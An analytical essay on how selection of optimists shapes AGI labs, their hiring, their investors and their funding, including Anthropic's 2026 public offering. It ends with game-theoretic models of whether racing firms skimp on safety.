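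Yann LeCun's departure from Meta at the end of 2025 involved doubt about the feasibility of one route to AGI. He had long argued that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He did not dismiss the goal itself, since in 2024 he had said that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. He stayed in the race by founding a company to build AI around "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and which he considered a more feasible route.

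Doubts about language models may not have been Yann LeCun's only reason for leaving Meta. A few months earlier, the company had put Alexandr Wang in charge of its new superintelligence division, and LeCun may have left partly because he had lost influence. Whatever his reasons, his departure made beliefs about language models more uniform within Meta but didn't change the number of sceptics in the industry.

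### How companies come to share a belief

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, describes how a group can become more extreme when doubters leave. In evaporative cooling, the fastest atoms in a trap escape first and take a lot of energy with them, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. Yudkowsky suggests that, similarly, when a group's prophecy fails, the more sceptical members leave first, and the group loses the people who had restrained the fanatics.

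In evaporative cooling, a group's doubters leave, so its average conviction can rise without anyone changing their mind, as it can in the five-firm race. The usual explanation for growing fanaticism is instead that each member becomes more convinced, because people who have made sacrifices for a belief cannot bear to admit they were wrong.

Yudkowsky adds a second step, in which undecided people become more convinced because they now hear arguments from only one side. The first step, the departure of sceptics, raises average belief substantially only when many people leave. If a share f of the staff depart, the average belief of those who remain cannot rise by more than f. If a laboratory loses 1% of its researchers, all of them complete sceptics, average belief rises by at most one percentage point. Yudkowsky's evidence is anecdotes about cults, the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand and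 an internet mailing list, so it does not show how large the effect usually is.

The best-known departures from OpenAI do not fit the theory well either. The founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence left OpenAI to build powerful AI elsewhere. Losing people who disagreed with it about safety may have made OpenAI less cautious, but this is different from losing people who doubted that AGI was feasible. LeCun's departure from Meta is a better example of evaporative cooling, though it concerns only belief in language models.

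Beliefs at OpenAI also changed among people who stayed. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who served as a link between Musk and OpenAI, reported from a conversation with Altman that the Dota program's rapid improvement was apparently making staff worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. They were responding to evidence, though they may have overreacted to progress in a video game.

Hiring is probably a more important source of shared belief than resignation. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2005) shows that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course of action will attract employees who agree. Suppose a laboratory offers every researcher a $1 million bonus if its project works. A researcher who gives the project a 60% chance values the bonus at $600,000, and one who gives it 10% values it at $100,000. If both could earn the same elsewhere, the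 laboratory would have to pay the sceptic $500,000 more in salary. It will therefore tend to fill up with believers even if its managers never ask applicants what they believe.

Legg told TIME that in DeepMind job interviews he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive, and what risks it posed, to see how applicants reacted. Many people found the subject "completely bonkers", he said, and he wanted to know how comfortable applicants were with ideas beyond the current state of the art. An applicant could pass such a test by being open-minded, without sharing Legg's forecast.

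Not everyone at DeepMind was preoccupied with AGI. In 2023 a group that Legg had started for staff interested in the subject had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the company's employees. Some of the others probably agreed with him but didn't join. Even so, membership was voluntary, so people at DeepMind who speak publicly about AGI may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, predicts that shared beliefs are stronger among a firm's more important employees, and in older and more successful firms. These beliefs can persist despite turnover because the firm keeps recruiting people who share them. If this applies to AGI companies, surveys that include accountants and lawyers will understate how strongly the people who choose the research agree. The theory also implies that success can strengthen shared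 beliefs, so a link between conviction and performance would not show that conviction caused a laboratory's success.

OpenAI's early pay offers also sorted people, though not only by belief in feasibility. In February 2016 it was offering new researchers $175,000 a year plus a $125,000 bonus. Brockman noted that one candidate was earning $800,000 at Facebook and another $765,000 at Google, mostly in shares. He asked Musk whether the first candidate should join only if he was excited enough to take such a large pay cut. Musk replied that they should offer more.

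Someone who gives up $500,000 a year probably believes in the project, but staff at the nonprofit could not expect to get rich from AGI itself, because Altman had planned for their financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built. The pay cut therefore selected people who cared about the mission, and perhaps about keeping AGI out of Google's hands. When DeepMind was about to make counteroffers in December 2015, Altman reported that his recruits felt DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side, but he did not mention how soon they expected AGI.

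### Staying in without believing

A company may also stay in the race because it fears losing to a rival. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the risk of under-investing in AI was much greater than the risk of over-investing. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Meta, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that he thought the risk of being too slow was higher.

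Suppose an established company joins the five-firm race. The prize is worth $100 billion, and the company would lose an existing business worth $300 billion if a rival succeeded first. If the breakthrough is feasible and some rival will eventually achieve it, winning is worth $400 billion to the company. Ignoring interest, its exit threshold falls from 10% to 2.5%. It would enter even if it put feasibility at 5%, the estimate that kept out the most sceptical of the original firms. Its executives can therefore spend as much as the believers while privately thinking the research will probably fail.

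IBM has no search engine or social network to protect, which may be another reason for its absence. Newcomers can fear a rival too. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. He and Altman had no business to lose, but they valued stopping Google from being first. They therefore needed less confidence that AGI was feasible to enter, although they could hardly have feared Google's success without thinking it possible.

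Companies can also contribute to the race for ordinary commercial reasons. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. The draft agreement listed Microsoft's goals as speeding up deep learning on its cloud service, attracting new developers and gaining joint publicity. None of these goals required AGI to be feasible. In March 2018 Zilis wrote that the possible corporate investors OpenAI was talking to seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons".

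Selection for belief should therefore be weaker among large technology companies than among startups, though this does not apply to the scientists the large companies hire. When Microsoft, Amazon and Google took on the founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, executives with defensive motives put believers in charge of important parts of the work. So a survey of the companies' researchers would overstate how hopeful the people paying for the research were.

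### People who left no emails

The surviving documents come mostly from people who succeeded. OpenAI's emails are public because its founders went to court over a company that had become very valuable, and nobody would have fought such a lawsuit over a failed nonprofit. The two sides also chose much of what was released. OpenAI published some emails, partly redacted, to defend itself, and others were court exhibits. Important conversations took place by telephone or in person, so the emails don't include them.

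People who believed in AGI and failed are harder to find. Legg once worked at Webmind, a startup with similar ambitions that collapsed in 2001. His boss there was Ben Goertzel, who helped him to popularise the term AGI. We know about Webmind partly because Legg later became famous. Others may have been as confident as Legg was in 2009 but never found an investor, and few of their blog posts will have survived.

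The history of flight has the same problem. French enthusiasts founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flying machines in 1863, forty years before the Wright brothers flew. A historian would need the forecasts of both the society's members and the Wrights to learn how well early conviction predicted success.

People who never entered have left even less evidence. A researcher who thought AGI was a century away would not have written a founding announcement, and may never have recorded an opinion. The applicants who reacted badly to Legg's questions would be especially useful to study. If DeepMind kept notes of those interviews, a researcher could use them to estimate how much of its employees' optimism predated their jobs there.

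## Investors: who pays for near-term AGI, and on what beliefs

Few founders can pay for an AI laboratory themselves, so even a convinced founder usually needs investors. Outside funding can strengthen the selection of optimists, because a founder who can approach many investors needs to persuade only the most hopeful few. It can also weaken that selection if investors judge the odds well and can stop a project that is going badly.

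### A price that leaves out the sceptics

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that a share's price can depend on optimists alone. As CFA Institute's *Breadth of Ownership and Stock Returns* (2003) explains, this happens when investors cannot easily sell the share short. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. Sceptics who cannot do this, and who own no shares to sell, can only decline to buy, so their doubts do not lower the price.

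Suppose a laboratory will be worth $100 billion if it achieves AGI and nothing if it does not. It needs to raise $3 billion. Ten investors have $1 billion each, and they put the chance of success at 60%, 50%, 40%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%. On average they think the laboratory is worth $24 billion. But it needs only three of them, so it can ask for a valuation of $40 billion, the most that the third most hopeful investor will accept. An outsider who infers the odds from that price will think investors give AGI a 40% chance.

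The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Least hopeful buyer needed | Highest possible valuation |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 40% | $40 billion |
| Two sceptics each sell $1 billion of shares short | 20% | $20 billion |
| The laboratory needs $8 billion | 10% | $10 billion |
| The most hopeful investor borrows another $2 billion | 60% | $60 billion |

Short selling lowers the share price because buyers must absorb the borrowed shares as well as the newly issued ones. As a laboratory's costs rise, it has to raise money from people who are more doubtful, which should weaken the selection of optimists among investors. Borrowing by investors strengthens that selection, because one enthusiast can then invest as much as three could without loans.

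Disagreement also raises the valuation. Bart and Masse (1981) describe Miller's argument that the price can rise when opinions diverge but their average stays the same, as long as the optimistic minority can buy the whole supply. If the three most hopeful investors estimated 75%, 60% and 55%, and the other seven became pessimistic enough to keep the average at 24%, the laboratory could ask for a valuation of $55 billion. A dispute about feasibility can therefore make a modest sum easier to raise.

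Evidence from listed shares is mixed. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports significant overvaluation among shares that are both subject to wide disagreement and hard to sell short, and notes that earlier tests had looked at only one of these conditions. But Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006), in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, found that shares with more disagreement later earned higher returns, whereas Miller's argument predicts lower ones. Their measure of disagreement was meant to exclude the uncertainty that all analysts share.

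Miller's condition holds more clearly for private companies, whose shares sceptics can rarely borrow. Someone who doubts OpenAI can only bet against listed companies connected with it, such as SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that owns about 13% of OpenAI. This is a poor substitute. When *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) reported SoftBank's latest results, the company's shares had lost about a third of their value over the year but had risen nearly 14% that day.

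OpenAI's valuation rarely changes. According to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* (2026), SoftBank has not changed the value of its OpenAI stake since March 2026, although listed AI shares have come under pressure. An unlisted company gets a new valuation only when it raises money or somebody sells shares, and both require a willing buyer.

Sceptics have had a more direct target since 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued it at about $1.1 trillion counting only the shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the sale price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

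Anthropic's offering equalled only about 7% of the shares already issued. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, and the co-founders and largest holders up to a year, although holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner. While so few shares trade, a fairly small group of enthusiasts can set the price, and short sellers have fewer shares to borrow. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors, which brings in more buyers but does not help sceptics bet against the stock.

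If Miller was right, the price should tend to fall as more shares become available, even without bad news about AI. Ofek and Richardson's 2003 study of the dot-com boom found that internet shares fell substantially when similar restrictions expired. Insiders may sell because they have too much of their wealth in one company, so a fall would not show that they had lost faith in AGI. Large offerings are also generally volatile. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the bank Truist of 32 of the biggest, more than half of which fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

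### Backers who know the odds

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to be over-optimistic, because they do not share in the gains from a spectacular success. *The borrower's curse* (De Meza and Southey, 1996) models small businesses on the assumption that over-optimists dominate new entrants while banks are well informed. It argues that this can explain why so many small firms fail, why they rely on bank loans rather than sell shares, and why banks limit how much they lend.

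Suppose a founder needs $100,000 for a business that will be worth $300,000 if it succeeds and $50,000 if it fails. She thinks it has an 80% chance of success, and the bank thinks it has a 50% chance. The bank would recover only $50,000 if the business failed, so it must ask for $150,000 back to break even. An investor who agreed with the bank would ask for 57% of the shares. The founder chooses the loan because, by her odds, it will cost her $130,000 on average, while the shares would cost her $143,000.

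The bank has protected itself, but she will still borrow. She expects to end up with $120,000, so she will leave a job worth $100,000. A realist would have kept the job, because the bank's odds give her an expected $75,000. Well-informed lenders reduce the selection of optimists only if they refuse some loans. Economists usually treat such refusals as a sign that the government should encourage more lending, but *Irrational exuberance, entrepreneurial finance and public policy* (Coelho, de Meza and Reyniers, 2004) draws the opposite conclusion if the applicants are too optimistic.

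A cautious backer could end a race much sooner. In the five-firm example, the most hopeful firm gives up after 27 years. If all five firms depended on one backer who started with their average belief of 43% and applied the same exit threshold, the funding would stop after about six years.

Investors can also keep the right to intervene later. *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2009) shows that optimists will choose short-term debt and realists long-term debt. Short-term debt falls due early, and a founder who can't repay it loses control to the investor. An optimist thinks this is unlikely, so she readily accepts the risk in return for a lower interest rate. The investor accepts the lower rate because he thinks it quite likely that he will get to take control. Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism* adds that an optimistic founder probably won't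 revise a failing plan until an investor makes her.

As predicted, Landier and Thesmar found that French entrepreneurs whose expectations had proved too high used more short-term debt, even after allowing for how risky their firms were. Chicago Booth reports that optimists with short-term debt also tended to perform better. Investors may have helped them, or lenders may have offered such loans to the more promising firms.

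AI laboratories raise most of their money by selling shares, but Landier and Thesmar say that similar results hold for other kinds of contract. Anthropic's shareholders have much less power than the investors in Landier and Thesmar's model. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so the public can't replace management after bad news.

Shareholders can still refuse to buy more shares, but Anthropic may not need to ask them for some time. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised $107.3 billion, including $26 billion from other companies. It has promised to spend roughly $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months.

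SoftBank's lenders have somewhat more protection. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) describes a $10 billion loan tied to the value of OpenAI's shares. If that value falls far enough, SoftBank may have to provide more collateral or repay early. The loan resembles the short-term debt that Landier and Thesmar describe. However, the value may not change until OpenAI next raises money, so the lenders could learn of bad news late.

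Other lenders need no opinion about OpenAI. SoftBank has a $25 billion loan secured on its shares in Arm, a chip designer, and the lenders can take those shares if it does not repay. They are exposed to AI only because Arm's share price depends partly on demand for AI chips. SoftBank resembles the hopeful investor in the table who borrows to buy more shares. It raised $56.5 billion in the quarter to September, partly to replace older loans. SoftBank reported debt equal to 15.9% of the value of its holdings, against its normal limit of 25%. If its debt stayed the same, its holdings would have to lose about 36% of their value for SoftBank to reach that limit.

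### Learning only from projects that went ahead

In Jehiel's model, investors can learn only from projects that somebody funded, so experience may not make them less optimistic. How much this misleads them depends on which projects other investors choose to fund.

Suppose a project costs $1 million and is equally likely to return $1.8 million or nothing. If it will succeed, it looks good to half of investors and middling to the other half. If it will fail, it looks middling to half and bad to the other half. A project that looks middling therefore has a 50% chance of success and an expected return of $900,000, so an investor should turn it down.

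She looks up earlier projects that seem middling to her. If each investor funded good and middling proposals, all the successes got money but only half of the failures did. Two thirds of the middling-looking projects in her records therefore succeeded, since some had looked good to the people who funded them. She expects to get back $1.2 million, so she invests, and loses $100,000 on average.

An investor who judges projects by the record of funded ones would be misled further if her colleagues were more careful. If everyone else had funded only projects that looked good to them, every project on record would have succeeded, and she would think a middling project was certain to succeed. Jehiel shows more generally that this kind of investor becomes more overoptimistic as the share of rational investors grows. The losses are greatest when investors' impressions of projects are moderately informative.

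An investor who notices that projects tend to disappoint may overcorrect and reject projects worth funding. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2024) describes an entrepreneur who subtracts the average amount by which past estimates exceeded actual returns from each new estimate. Suppose projects cost $400,000 and return anything from nothing to $1 million, all equally likely. Her estimates are exactly right 60% of the time and random otherwise. She should fund any project with an estimate above about $333,000, but she ends up requiring an estimate of $500,000. Her records consist of projects with high estimates, which tend to disappoint, and she wrongly applies the same correction to modest estimates, which do not.

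An AI investor could make either mistake. Someone who judges new laboratories by comparing them with OpenAI and Anthropic seems more likely to be too optimistic, because proposals that nobody funded have left no results. However, both models concern investors who can learn from many finished projects. They help explain why someone might overpay for a laboratory, but not why she thinks AGI is feasible, since she has no earlier successes to learn from.

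### What three investors have said

SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, said in October 2023 that AGI would arrive within ten years. SoftBank first invested in OpenAI a year later, so he probably did not adopt the belief to defend that investment, although SoftBank already owned most of the chip designer Arm, which could benefit from optimism about AI. By February 2025 he had a stake in OpenAI to promote, and at an event with Altman in Tokyo he said AGI would come much sooner than the two to three years he had predicted a few months earlier.

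By October 2026 SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son's case for such spending depends on both how much AI will be worth and when it will arrive. In December 2025 he argued that if AI eventually produced a tenth of the world's output, trillions of dollars of investment would pay for themselves. A tenth of world output is more than $10 trillion a year. Someone could accept this argument and still expect AGI to take decades, though the investment would take much longer to pay off.

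Belief in AGI does not explain why Son chose OpenAI, since it is equally a reason to own shares in rival laboratories. According to Observer, he told an audience in Tokyo on 18 November that he had turned Anthropic down because SoftBank was already an investor in OpenAI. We can't infer from this which company he thought more likely to succeed.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main early corporate backer, was more restrained. In January 2025 it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing and kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity. Two months later analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen, citing unnamed industry contacts, reported that Microsoft had abandoned data-centre projects totalling about two gigawatts, largely because it had decided not to support additional training by OpenAI. They said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity.

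Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave commercial reasons. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he did not want Microsoft to depend on hosting one large customer, or to own too much of a single generation of chips. In February he had told Patel that companies' claims to have reached AGI were "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that economic growth was a better test. He also expected others to build too many data centres, making capacity cheap to rent in 2027 and 2028. None of these statements implies that AGI is infeasible, and Microsoft had planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year.

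OpenAI found other suppliers. Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for it, and The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed people, a contract worth about $300 billion over five years. By September, the cloud company CoreWeave had announced contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion, and Amazon announced one for $38 billion in November. Microsoft remained a supplier, and OpenAI promised in October to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

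Microsoft's caution therefore moved some of the work to other companies and may hardly have slowed it, much as the laboratory in the example of the ten investors needed only three. But a supplier need not believe in near-term AGI to do business with OpenAI. Oracle makes money if OpenAI can pay its bills, whether by selling chatbots, raising more money or building AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tied an investment fund much more explicitly to near-term AGI. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay of June 2024, he argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and he named his fund after the essay. The essay also advertised his beliefs to potential clients. The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025 and had gained 47% in the first half of that year.

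The fund's gains are weak evidence about AGI. It invests mainly in listed companies that supply chips, power and data centres, and these companies do well when spending on AI rises, whether or not AGI arrives. Investors who thought AGI impossible but expected others to keep spending could have bought the same shares. Some of the fund's clients reportedly agreed to leave their money in it for years, giving up the power to withdraw after bad news. In Landier and Thesmar's model, short-term debt gives investors that protection.

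### Paying for products rather than AGI

Someone can also invest in a laboratory simply because its products sell. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal, citing the company's stock-market filing. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.29 billion, mostly from a non-cash charge on convertible notes, according to reports on the filing.

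So customers were paying for nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs, including research. As revenue from customers approaches the cost of research, a firm's exit threshold approaches zero, and its investors can stay invested without believing AGI is near.

Investors do need to believe in growth. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Suppose an investor expects the company eventually to keep 30% of its revenue as profit and the market to value it at 25 times that profit. To earn 10% a year for three years, she needs annual revenue to reach about $270 billion, roughly four times the annualized third-quarter figure. This is ambitious, but she could expect better programming tools and office software to produce that growth even if she thinks AGI is decades away.

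Anthropic also needs growth to meet its spending commitments. The $895 billion it has promised to spend is about 13 times its annual revenue at the current pace, and more than twice what the largest data-centre companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. The part due after the first year would come to about $92 billion a year if spread evenly over nine years. Anthropic would have to find that money from sales or investors even if AGI never arrived.

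Anthropic's valuation comes from a public offering and daily trading, while SoftBank's accounts imply about $840 billion for OpenAI, close to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from March. The Tech Portal mentions talk in early October of a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic but doesn't say who was discussing it, so this figure deserves much less weight than the offering price.

Some investors have another commercial reason to take part. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power, together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately. That is about 3% of Anthropic's promised spending, nearly all of which is for computing. If the investment helped these companies win or keep even a modest part of those orders, they could recover it without AGI or a rise in the share price.

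An investor may also pay more for shares than she thinks they are worth, because she believes someone more optimistic may later pay even more. Suppose she values a laboratory at $40 billion but sees an even chance that someone will offer $60 billion next year. If nobody does, she will still own something she values at $40 billion, so the shares are worth $50 billion to her today.

Staff may provide better evidence, because they know the research and already own shares. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who sells none has both her job and her savings tied to one company, much like the executives who held on to their stock options. Taxes or loyalty might also stop her from selling, so researchers would learn most by comparing her decision with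 an AGI forecast she had made privately beforehand.

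## Whether convinced racers take more risks with safety

A breakthrough can succeed and still end badly for the racer who achieves it. Suppose d is the chance that success leads to a disaster, and L is what the disaster would cost the racer. A firm in the five-firm race should then take part only if

pλ[(1 − d)V − dL] ≥ c.

In this illustration, λ is 0.1, the prize V is $100 billion and research costs $1 billion a year, as before, and L is also $100 billion. A firm that sees no danger enters if it thinks the goal is at least 10% likely to be feasible. That threshold rises to 12.5% for a firm that puts d at 10%, and to 25% for one that puts d at 30%. A firm that puts d at 50% never enters, even if it is certain that the goal is feasible.

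Entry therefore favours people who think the breakthrough is safe as well as people who think it is feasible. Suppose nine founders each hold a different combination of one of three feasibility beliefs (15%, 30% or 60%) and one of three estimates of danger (10%, 30% or 50%). Five enter. Their average feasibility belief is 39%, only slightly above the whole group's 35%, but their average estimate of danger is 18%, compared with the group's 30%.

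Among those five, the founders who are more confident of feasibility are also more worried about the danger. The one who puts feasibility at 15% entered only because she puts the danger at 10%, while the other four put the danger at 20% on average. Entry alone produced this pattern, since the two beliefs were unrelated among the original nine. An outsider who met only the racers might wrongly conclude that taking AGI seriously makes people fear it.

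The selection is weaker when other people would bear most of the harm. If a firm would lose only the prize in a disaster, L is zero, and a firm that puts d at 50% enters if it thinks the breakthrough has at least a 20% chance of being feasible.

### Precautions and delays

Being confident that a breakthrough is feasible need not make a racer less careful. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion now and would cut expected disaster losses by $10 billion if AGI proves feasible. The measure is worth buying only if the probability that AGI is feasible exceeds 10%. A convinced racer should therefore buy it, while a company that puts that probability at 5% and stays in the race to sell chatbots should not.

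A delay is different, because a lead is worth something only if the goal is feasible. Suppose that, if AGI is feasible, six more months of testing would lower a firm's chance of winning the $100 billion by 10 percentage points and cut its expected disaster losses by $8 billion. The firm would give up $10 billion in expected winnings to save $8 billion. Its estimate of the probability that AGI is feasible scales both amounts equally, so it should refuse to wait whether that estimate is 20% or 90%. If testing saved $12 billion, it should wait in both cases.

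Racers who are more confident that a breakthrough is feasible will accept more danger before they quit. A firm that puts feasibility at 20% should quit once it puts d above 25%. The limit is 40% for a firm that puts feasibility at 50%, and 44% for one that puts it at 90%. An alarming accident could therefore drive out the doubters and leave the believers, even if nobody changed their mind about feasibility. But the limit hardly rises once a racer is fairly confident, so making her certain would add little to the danger she accepts.

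### The belief that somebody worse would win

A racer who expects disaster may still enter if she thinks a less careful rival would otherwise win. Suppose a firm puts the chance of disaster, d, at 50% for its own AI and 80% for its rival's, and thinks the rival is sure to succeed eventually if the goal is feasible. Winning now also spares the firm an expected loss of $80 billion. The firm should enter once it thinks the goal has a 12.5% chance of being feasible, the same threshold as for a firm that puts d at 10% and ignores its rivals.

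This depends heavily on how likely the rival is to win. If the firm gives the rival only a 50% chance of building AGI in its absence, its entry threshold rises to 25%. If it puts that chance at 10%, it should stay out however feasible it thinks AGI is.

Amodei has long argued along these lines. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on a January 2026 essay by Amodei, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's flat statement that others would go ahead regardless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if things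 have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast and a 60% chance when anyone else does.

Anthropic's entry into the race reduces the danger only if it doesn't make the companies much less careful. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of causing disaster and its rival has a 40% chance. If the careful company enters and wins half the time, the overall danger falls from 40% to 30%. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds 15 percentage points to each risk, the danger rises to 45%, and the careful company should have stayed out.

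Amodei argues that Anthropic's example works in the other direction. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can happen but replies that Anthropic also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. Neither author measures the two effects. The argument for entering the race to make it safer is also equally tempting to every laboratory. Three equally careful laboratories could each estimate their own danger at 20% and the others' at 40%, and each enter to protect the world from the other two.

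An American slowdown might not let Chinese laboratories catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects that restricting American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This would not reassure an American laboratory that fears losing to another American laboratory.

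### A race in which everyone agrees about feasibility

Rivalry can make a race dangerous without any selection of optimists. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams who all know somebody will build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

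A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it does not mind who wins.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

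s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

The next table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team in the race as much as the largest possible lead in capability.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
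| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them and more information about capability all raise the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind could lose by being careful. However, Armstrong and his co-authors find that extra teams make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

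The model can be extended to teams that doubt whether AI is feasible. In this extension, the only drawback of precautions is a worse position in the race. A team's belief about feasibility therefore multiplies both the gain and the loss from cutting precautions by the same factor, and its choice of safety level s stays the same. Optimism about danger does change that choice. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know neither their own capability nor their rival's, and think that skimping on safety is 20% less dangerous than it is. They lower their safety level from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the true chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

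### Distrust as a reason to keep going

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why two firms that would both prefer to stop might carry on.

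Each firm in their model improves its technology at the same steady speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. Both firms are sure that the technology will advance, and they agree about how dangerous it is.

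If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit to how long the race can last. A firm wants to continue as long as pulling ahead of a stationary rival would raise its profits by a larger percentage per year than the yearly risk of disaster. After that, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will notice and stop too. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's parameters, their formulas imply that a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 years, with a 44% chance that disaster had already struck. Two active rivals might continue for up to 3.5 years, by which time the chance would be 78%.

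Stopping is harder when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In another of their examples, with a yearly hazard of 1, stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each firm. Racing for ever is worth about 1.2 years, because disaster usually comes soon, and stopping is worth only 0.7 years if the rival never notices. If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, both can end up racing for ever, even though each is responding sensibly to the other.

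Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If news takes two years on average, a firm maximizing its own profit should stop first only if it puts the chance that its rival is rational above about 17%. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, that figure rises to about 38%, so a firm needs more confidence in its rival's rationality to stop first when the technology is less dangerous.

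Faster news about a rival does not always help firms stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes three years, both can stop on an agreed date, because waiting to check on the rival would be too dangerous. If it takes one year, each prefers to keep racing until it has confirmation, so neither stops. Stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow is worthwhile only if news arrives within about seven months.

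A rival who never stops may be rational, since a founder who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible would not stop either. Such founders are more likely to enter the race. A worried racer who understands this has reason to trust her rivals less, so selection for low estimates of danger could keep her racing even though she does not share them.

### What leaders have said about catastrophe

Several founders of AGI companies have sounded at least as worried about AI as other researchers, though they should be less worried if entry selected strongly for people who see little danger. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a 2011 online interview, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like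 human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly.

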